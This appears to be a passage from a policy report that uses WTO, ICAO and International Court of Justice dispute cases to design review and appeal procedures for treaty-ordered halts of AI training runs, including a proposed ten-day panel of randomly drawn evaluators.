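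The same rule applies to requests for panels. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot block the panel alone.

If the loser does not comply, members can authorise the winner, again by reverse consensus, to suspend trade benefits equal in value to the harm it suffers. Until then, the loser can usually keep the disputed measure in place, and it owes nothing for the harm done during the case. This may be tolerable for a tariff, but a similar rule for AI would let a country finish training the model while the case was still under way.

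WTO rules allow nine months from the creation of a panel to a decision on its report, or twelve with an appeal, but cases often take much longer. On 25 April 2025 the WTO created a panel to hear China's complaint about EU duties on electric cars, according to the secretariat's note *European Union*. The panel had no members until 13 October, and the following April both sides requested significantly more time to write their submissions, according to the US trade representative's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China*. SamSearch's *EU Enforcement of Duties on Chinese Electric Vehicles Sparks Trade Dispute* lists the final report as expected in the second quarter of 2027.

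Enforcement adds more years. The EU complained about American duties on Spanish olives in January 2019 and won in 2021. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO news item republished by the Shanghai university SUFE, reports that the EU received permission to retaliate only in late 2025.

### Contested science in the beef hormones dispute

In 1989 the European Communities, now the EU, banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. European regulators feared that residues in the meat could cause cancer, while the United States said the hormones were safe if used properly. Before the ban took effect, the Europeans had used the old consensus rule to block an American request for technical experts to examine it. Under the new rules they could not block a panel, and the United States obtained one in May 1996.

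WTO rules let a panel ask for a joint report from an expert review group, which normally excludes citizens of the two sides. The panel in the hormones dispute instead questioned several scientists individually, after consulting both governments about whom to choose. The EU objected to this method, but the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals court, ruled in January 1998 that the panel could set its own rules for individual experts. Individual questioning suits a dispute over halting AI training because it shows where the experts disagree, which a joint report may hide.

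One expert, George Lucier, disagreed with the others. He estimated that hormones in meat might cause about one in a million women to develop breast cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority scientific view from a respected source, but it found that Lucier's estimate was not enough to support the ban because he had not based it on a study of hormone residues in meat. The EU lost because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment, although nobody had proved that the meat was safe.

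A halt council could lose in the same way if its treaty required a full risk assessment. The WTO's food safety agreement has a more useful model. It lets a government restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, provided the government seeks more evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. A 14-day halt with compulsory testing would fit this model well.

The EU did not lift the ban, and in July 1999 the United States received permission to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year. The EU paid for new studies, revised its law in 2003 and argued that it now complied. A second panel disagreed in 2008, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding because two of the panel's scientific advisers had helped write the international assessments that the EU was disputing. The Appellate Body also held that a panel should ask whether respectable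 science and coherent reasoning support a government's assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

That limited kind of review is still influential. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes a later panel that started from the Appellate Body's approach to food safety cases. For AI, such a review would be quick and would expose little secret data, since reviewers could work from the test reports. But they might miss a fault in the testing software if nobody ran the tests again. A factual challenge to a halt therefore needs fresh tests, run by people who did not take part in the first ones.

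The two sides settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef and the United States agreed to reduce its retaliation, which ended in 2011. The EU still bans the hormones, so in effect it accepted the trade penalty to keep its law. A halt treaty should not let a rich country keep training by accepting trade penalties.

### Appeals to an empty court

The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Its rulings were adopted unless governments agreed by consensus to reject them (reverse consensus), but appointing new members required ordinary consensus, so one government could block an appointment. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it disliked some of his rulings, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. Only three members remained by December 2019, and two of their terms ended that month,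 according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020). The last member left in 2020.

Some of the American complaints were reasonable. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five, including that the Appellate Body ignored its 90-day deadline and treated its own reports as precedents. At a meeting in November 2026, the United States said it had identified 56 cases of overreach between 2000 and 2019. At the same meeting Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, asked for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused again.

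The vacancies did more damage because members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete, and an appeal cannot be completed while the court has no judges. A losing government can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by "appealing into the void". If reports had taken effect during appeals, losing governments would have had to comply, and the United States might have had a reason to help fill the seats.

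The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* reports that the WTO had counted 32 such appeals by April 2025. At least two more followed. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel duties. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against its clean energy tax credits, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026) argues that the American case shows how countries demanding new subsidy rules can break existing ones without meaningful consequence.

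Governments still use the WTO dispute system. They filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Some now negotiate after a ruling instead of appealing. Taiwan won a case against India in April 2023, but the two sides have repeatedly postponed adoption of the panel report, most recently until October 2026, according to Third World Network.

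WTO panels still have members because the director-general can appoint them if the two sides can't agree. An AI treaty should copy this rule for its reviewers. If a halt stayed in force during review, the host would not gain by leaving seats empty, but a rival could block appointments to prolong the halt.

### The substitute arrangement

In 2020 the EU, China and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators, who are chosen at random from a pool of ten. The arbitrators' award binds both sides without a vote. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, membership rose to 62, covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU and its 27 member states count as 28 of the 62.

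The arrangement produced only two awards in its first six years, both within 90 days of the appeal. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) examines the first, which concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia lost in December 2022 and had still not fully complied three years later. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) describes the second, a patent dispute in which, in July 2025, the arbitrators overturned a panel's finding in China's favour and ruled for the EU.

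The arrangement may have had more influence than its two awards suggest, because a losing party that cannot block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body may decide not to appeal at all. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* discusses two cases, over EU limits on steel imports and Costa Rican restrictions on Mexican avocados, in which the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal but neither side appealed. The EU and Turkey, which has not joined the arrangement, also agreed to a one-off arbitration over medicines.

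China's membership is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, since it shows that China will accept binding rulings from people it cannot veto. But trade disputes rarely involve national security, and when it joined, China already knew the rules it might break. The United States and India have stayed out. According to Lari-Williams, India argues that a successful substitute would reduce the pressure on the United States to restore the original court.

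An arrangement among willing states also works better for trade than for AI. Two members that settle a dispute over frozen fries benefit even though the United States has not joined. An arrangement to review AI halts would do little about a dangerous training run in a country that had refused to take part.

### A ten-day technical panel

An AI treaty could avoid much of this by using one fast stage of review for factual challenges. The developer or host would have 24 hours to object to a halt. The treaty's secretariat would draw three evaluators at random from a standing roster, excluding citizens of the host, the sponsors and the host's main rival, as well as anyone who had worked on the original tests. The evaluators would rule within ten days of the halt, which would stay in force during the review. If the treaty required a council vote to extend a halt beyond 14 days, members would have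 at least four days to read the ruling before they voted.

Suppose each of the panel's three evaluators is as accurate as the nine institutes, with an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous run and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one. If the panel lifts a halt only when none of the three flags the run, it would lift 73% of halts on safe runs and 0.8% of halts on dangerous ones. The share of halts that are on safe runs would fall from 45% before review to about 18% after it. This assumes independent errors, so the evaluators would need to use different tests from those that led to the halt.

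Evaluators may not be that accurate in ten days. If each had only a 50% chance of finding a real danger in that time, the panel would lift one justified halt in eight. Drafters could require the panel to identify a specific fault in the original finding before it lifts a halt. If the panel could not find the fault behind a false alarm, the developer would then have to wait for the council's vote.

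To reduce leaks, the evaluators could work at the developer's site, on its computers, and take away only their findings. If the American government still refused to let foreigners examine its most advanced model, the ten-day clock should stop along with the 14-day one. If the panel itself missed its deadline, the halt should still go to the council on day 14. The deadline would put some pressure on the reviewers, but missing it wouldn't decide the case.

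Choosing reviewers at random would leave governments little time to influence them, and withholding their names until after the ruling would make influence harder still. But few people can test a frontier model, and intelligence agencies could probably guess which of them had travelled to the data centre. Limits on payment and future jobs, like those for voting experts, would protect the reviewers better than secrecy alone.

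Claims about procedure or powers need lawyers rather than evaluators. A separate legal panel could hear these claims on the same timetable, since it would not need access to the model. Drafters might allow a further appeal to a permanent court, as the international aviation convention does, but the halt should not depend on how quickly that court works.

A party that successfully challenged a halt would still have lost ten days of training. WTO members discussed in October 2026 whether to make panel reports final, which would shorten cases but not compensate for past losses. An AI treaty could create a common fund to pay for the idle chips, but it could not easily compensate a company whose competitor had released a better model in the meantime.

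## Appeal to the International Court of Justice

The obvious court for a further appeal is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, whose 15 judges settle legal disputes between states. Its judgments are final and bind the parties. The Court works far too slowly to decide whether a particular training run should stop, but it could rule on what the treaty means while the halt continues. Even such a ruling would probably need the consent of the United States and China, which have mostly avoided the Court's jurisdiction.

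### Four routes to the Court

A state has to accept the Court's jurisdiction before the judges can decide a case against it. In a handbook, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) lists three ways to do this. A state can sign a special agreement about one dispute, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or declare a general acceptance of its jurisdiction. A general acceptance applies only between states that have both made one, according to the ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022).

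The fourth route is an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question without binding anyone. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the Court any legal question, and the Assembly can authorise other UN bodies to ask legal questions about their own work. A single state cannot request an opinion, and no state can veto a request by the Assembly.

| Route | United States | China |
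|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Accepts some, mostly in older treaties, but has left several after other states sued | Usually refuses or opts out |
| General acceptance | Ended in 1986 | Disowned in 1972 |
| Special agreement | Used one to settle a sea boundary with Canada | Has never used one |
| Advisory opinion | Takes part in proceedings but treats opinions as non-binding | Same as the United States |

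The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. In 2005 it left a protocol on consular relations after losing a case about Mexicans on death row. China has never been a party to a case at the Court, and in 2016 it rejected another tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. The Security Council's five permanent members began talks in 1987 on widening the Court's jurisdiction but reached no agreement, according to the encyclopedia article *Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Only Britain among the five still has a general acceptance in force.

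Drafters who want binding judgments would need a treaty clause giving the Court jurisdiction, because a special agreement requires both sides' consent after the dispute has begun, when one of them usually gains from delay. More than 300 treaties have such a clause, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?*. But the encyclopedia article says these clauses have worked less well than special agreements, because a state that never wanted the case may refuse to comply.

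The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, has a milder version. Its members can take a dispute to the Court by mutual consent, so by joining, neither country agreed to let a rival sue it. The convention's governing bodies can also request an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises them.

Only states can be parties to a case, so a developer would need its government to sue, as it would at the WTO. In 1987, for example, the United States sued Italy on behalf of Raytheon, an American company, because the mayor of Palermo had requisitioned the company's factory there. The United States lost in 1989, 21 years after the requisition.

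The deciding body could not be a party either, so drafters would have to specify whom the host state should sue. The states that sponsored the halt would be the natural choice, but if the technical body had acted alone, there might be nobody to sue. The aviation convention avoids this problem because its council rules on disputes that one state brings against another.

### Appeals from the aviation council

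The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights. It has 193 member states, 36 of which sit on its Council. Under Article 84 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, the Council decides disputes about the convention that members cannot settle by negotiation. A Council member cannot vote on a dispute it is involved in. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ, or to an arbitral tribunal if both sides agree on one, and must notify the Council of the appeal within 60 days. The United States and China both belong to ICAO, so they have already accepted this kind of appeal on a narrower subject.

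Under Article 86, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, a decision on whether an international airline is complying with the convention stays in force during an appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An appeal suspends a decision on any other matter, so a government that appeals a ruling against it does not have to comply while the appeal is pending.

An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. A halt to a company's training run would stay in force during an appeal, while a finding that a government had broken the treaty would not take effect until the Court ruled. The treaty would have to state which kind of decision a halt is. Otherwise, because governments carry out halts, the host government could argue that the order was directed at the state and that its appeal suspended the order.

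The best-known appeals came from a dispute in the Gulf. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and that October Qatar complained to the Council. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction because the real dispute went beyond aviation, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states appealed five days later.

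In ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020), decided on 14 July 2020, the Court unanimously rejected the appeal and held by 15 votes to 1 that the Council could hear the case. It reached the same result that day in a parallel case about a second aviation treaty, ICJ's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article II* (2020). The appeals took two years and settled only whether the Council could consider Qatar's complaint. The four states lifted their restrictions in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the restrictions' legality.

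The Court examined whether the Council's decision was correct in law and was fairly lenient about the procedure. The four states had complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons, and that they had too little time to speak. The judges found that none of this had fundamentally undermined the fairness of the procedure, but added that they could review future decisions best if the Council explained them. This is a sensible standard for a halt, since a council that has to vote within days will make some harmless mistakes, though it should still record its reasons.

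The Council also needs a majority of all 36 members, or 19 votes, even when some members cannot vote. Three of the four states opposing Qatar sat on the Council, and the four argued that 17 votes, a majority of the remaining 33 members, should be enough. The choice of threshold did not affect the result, but it could in another case. Russia has brought a complaint against 37 states over their aviation sanctions and airspace closures, and *Moscow’s Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* suggests that this case may test the Council's ability to approve any decision. If 18 Council members were parties to one dispute, the other 18 could not reach 19 votes. An AI treaty with the same rule would let a state prevent the council from deciding a dispute by suing enough of its members.

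### The decision on flight MH17

The Council decided the merits of a dispute for the first time in 2025. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands had complained that Russia was responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Russia stopped taking part in the case in June 2024, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's announcement gave no vote count, but the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reported a large majority. The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June.

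Russia appealed to the Court on 18 September 2025. According to ASIL, a society of international lawyers, Russia argues that the convention does not apply in armed conflict, and disputes the Council's handling of the evidence and its finding that Russia was responsible. In June 2026 a Russian official said Russia still had to file its main written argument (РИА Новости, *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). By 5 November the foreign ministry said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). The Netherlands had hoped the decision would lead to talks on reparations, with a timetable, but Russia can now wait for the Court instead.

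Russia's main argument rests on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in wartime. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, argues that a state cannot use this exception in a war it started by aggression. Pezzano accepts that this reasoning would be hard to apply to MH17, because the legal status of the 2014 fighting is less clear than that of the 2022 invasion. Article 89 also covers any member that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be dangerous, because a government that feared losing an AI race could declare an emergency and keep training.

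The Council's procedure is still causing disputes. In March 2025 it voted 21 to 4, with 8 abstentions, to reject Iran's objections in a case about a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020. In its appeal to the Court, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), Iran complains that each side had 30 minutes to speak and that the Council then voted without deliberating. Iran also says that the Council changed part of its reasoning after the vote, which would mean that members had not voted on the explanation Iran received. A halt council could avoid this last complaint by voting on a written text and changing it only through another vote.

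### Disputed science in the whaling case

Appeals about jurisdiction raise mostly legal questions, whereas a dispute over a halt would probably also involve science. The Court dealt with contested science in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which Australia brought against Japan in 2010. The moratorium on commercial whaling did not cover whales killed "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had issued permits to kill 50 fin, 50 humpback and about 850 minke whales a year in the Antarctic.

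The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. They did not try to define good science or to work out whether Japanese officials really wanted the meat. Australia called two experts and Japan one, and each side's lawyers cross-examined the other's experts. The Court can appoint its own experts but did not. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes.

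On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exception. It accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research. But Japan had hardly considered non-lethal methods, had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill, and had published little after killing about 3,600 minke whales. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

The same test would work well for an AI treaty that exempted safety research. If a developer claimed that a large training run was meant to study deception, judges could ask why a smaller model would not be enough, without needing to understand the model in detail. The test is less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Judges could check whether the council had reasonable grounds for its finding, as in the WTO's limited review of food safety, but this might miss a fault in the testing software.

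Japan obeyed the order and cancelled its next Antarctic hunt. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about marine wildlife from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and two months later it began a new Antarctic programme with a yearly quota of 333 minke whales. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the whaling commission in 2019. A government that lost a case about an AI halt might similarly comply with the ruling and then prevent further suits against it.

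### How long the Court takes

The table gives the time from the request to the Court's decision in several cases. Provisional measures are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the judgment.

| Type of decision | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measures | Germany v. United States, on an execution (1999) | 1 day |
| | Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 days |
| | South Africa v. Israel (2024) | 28 days |
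| | Nicaragua v. Germany (2024), refused | 60 days |
| Advisory opinion | Palestinian mission in New York (1988) | 55 days |
| | Israel's wall in the West Bank (2004) | 7 months |
| | Climate change (2025) | 28 months |
| Judgment | India v. Pakistan, an aviation appeal (1972) | Just under 1 year |
| | Qatar airspace appeals (2020) | 2 years |
| | Whaling in the Antarctic (2014) | 3 years 10 months |

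In the earlier example, the technical body ordered a pause with seven days of training left. Only the first order in the table would have come in time. Even the fastest advisory opinion took almost four times as long as a 14-day halt.

The judges can grant provisional measures only if they find that they probably have jurisdiction, that the claim is plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. This test would probably favour halting, because lost training time is easier to remedy than an AI's escape. A state seeking to stop a dangerous run would therefore have a better chance than a host state seeking to lift a halt. But the judges would have to assess the danger within days, probably from conflicting test reports.

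A quick order may also achieve nothing. In the 1999 case, Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that day. Two years later the Court ruled that such orders are binding, yet Russia ignored the 2022 order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

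The main case can continue for years after an order. Germany was still contesting the Court's jurisdiction in Nicaragua's case in September 2026, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). In South Africa's case against Israel, the Court gave Israel until March 2026 to file its main written defence, according to CIL's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025). That deadline was more than two years after the case began. *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) similarly criticises the aviation system as ill-equipped to deal with immediate threats to safety.

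### Security Council orders and enforcement

An appeal would be even less certain if the Security Council had ordered the halt. In March 1992 Libya asked the Court to protect it from American and British demands to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. An aviation treaty allowed Libya to try the men itself. On 31 March, three days after the hearings ended, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions.

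The judges then refused provisional measures by 11 votes to 5. Under the UN Charter, members' duties to obey the Council override their other treaties, and this appeared to include the one Libya relied on. In 1998 the Court ruled that it could hear Libya's claims, but the parties dropped the cases in 2003 after settling, so the Court never decided whether it could overrule the Council. In 1971 it had said that it had no general power to review UN bodies' decisions, although it still considered objections to the resolutions in that case. Drafters could not safely promise a right to appeal against a halt that the Security Council had ordered.

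Enforcing a judgment also depends on the Security Council. Article 94 of the Charter obliges a state to obey the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If it refuses, the other party can ask the Security Council to act, but the Council can decline, and any permanent member can veto measures. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in June 1986. That October, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance, which eleven Council members had supported. The United States or China could likewise veto enforcement of a judgment about one of its training runs.

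American courts might not enforce a ruling either. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the International Court's judgment on Mexican prisoners without further legislation. An AI treaty would need national laws that let a court or regulator act on a ruling against a developer.

The Chicago Convention's penalties can be applied without the Security Council. Members must keep an airline out of their airspace if ICAO's Council decides that the airline is not complying with a final ruling, and ICAO's Assembly must suspend the votes of a state in default. An AI treaty could likewise suspend a state's votes and require members to stop selling it chips. As with the ozone treaty's trade rules, a ban on chip sales would put less pressure on the United States than on most countries.

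### Interpreting the treaty after a halt

The Court could still be useful if it only interpreted the treaty while the halt stayed in force. For example, it could decide whether a developer can avoid the compute threshold by splitting a training run into several smaller ones, or whether the council may halt a whole class of models at once. An answer two years later would not help the developer in the first case, but it would settle the rule for later cases, so governments could stop arguing about it at every vote.

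An advisory opinion is probably the easiest way to get the Court's view, because the treaty body could request one without naming a defendant. The General Assembly would have to authorise the body to make requests, as it has authorised the International Atomic Energy Agency. The body could also ask only about matters within its own work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because the organisation's job was to deal with the health effects. An AI body could avoid such a refusal by asking about its own treaty.

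Members could also agree in advance to treat the Court's opinions as decisive, as the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities provides. This would make an opinion nearly as strong as a judgment, so the United States and China might refuse. In a case about the Chagos Islands, both warned the Court against using advisory opinions to settle disputes between states that had not consented. They would probably object to a question about one of their own training runs, but would be less likely to object to a general question about the treaty's wording.

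A treaty clause that let states sue one another would be stronger but harder to get. Drafters could let members opt out of it, as many treaties do, but if the United States and China both opted out, the clause would cover few of the training runs that matter. Making the clause mandatory could keep both countries out of the treaty, and that risk is not worth taking for rulings that would arrive years after the halt.

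Late rulings could also discourage justified halts. If the Court found a halt unlawful, the host might demand compensation from the states that sponsored it, and future sponsors might hesitate even when the evidence was strong. The treaty could limit the Court to declaring what the rules mean, and require that compensation for unlawful halts come from the common fund. It should also state that a pending case neither lifts a halt nor stops the 14-day clock, so that neither side can exploit the Court's slowness.
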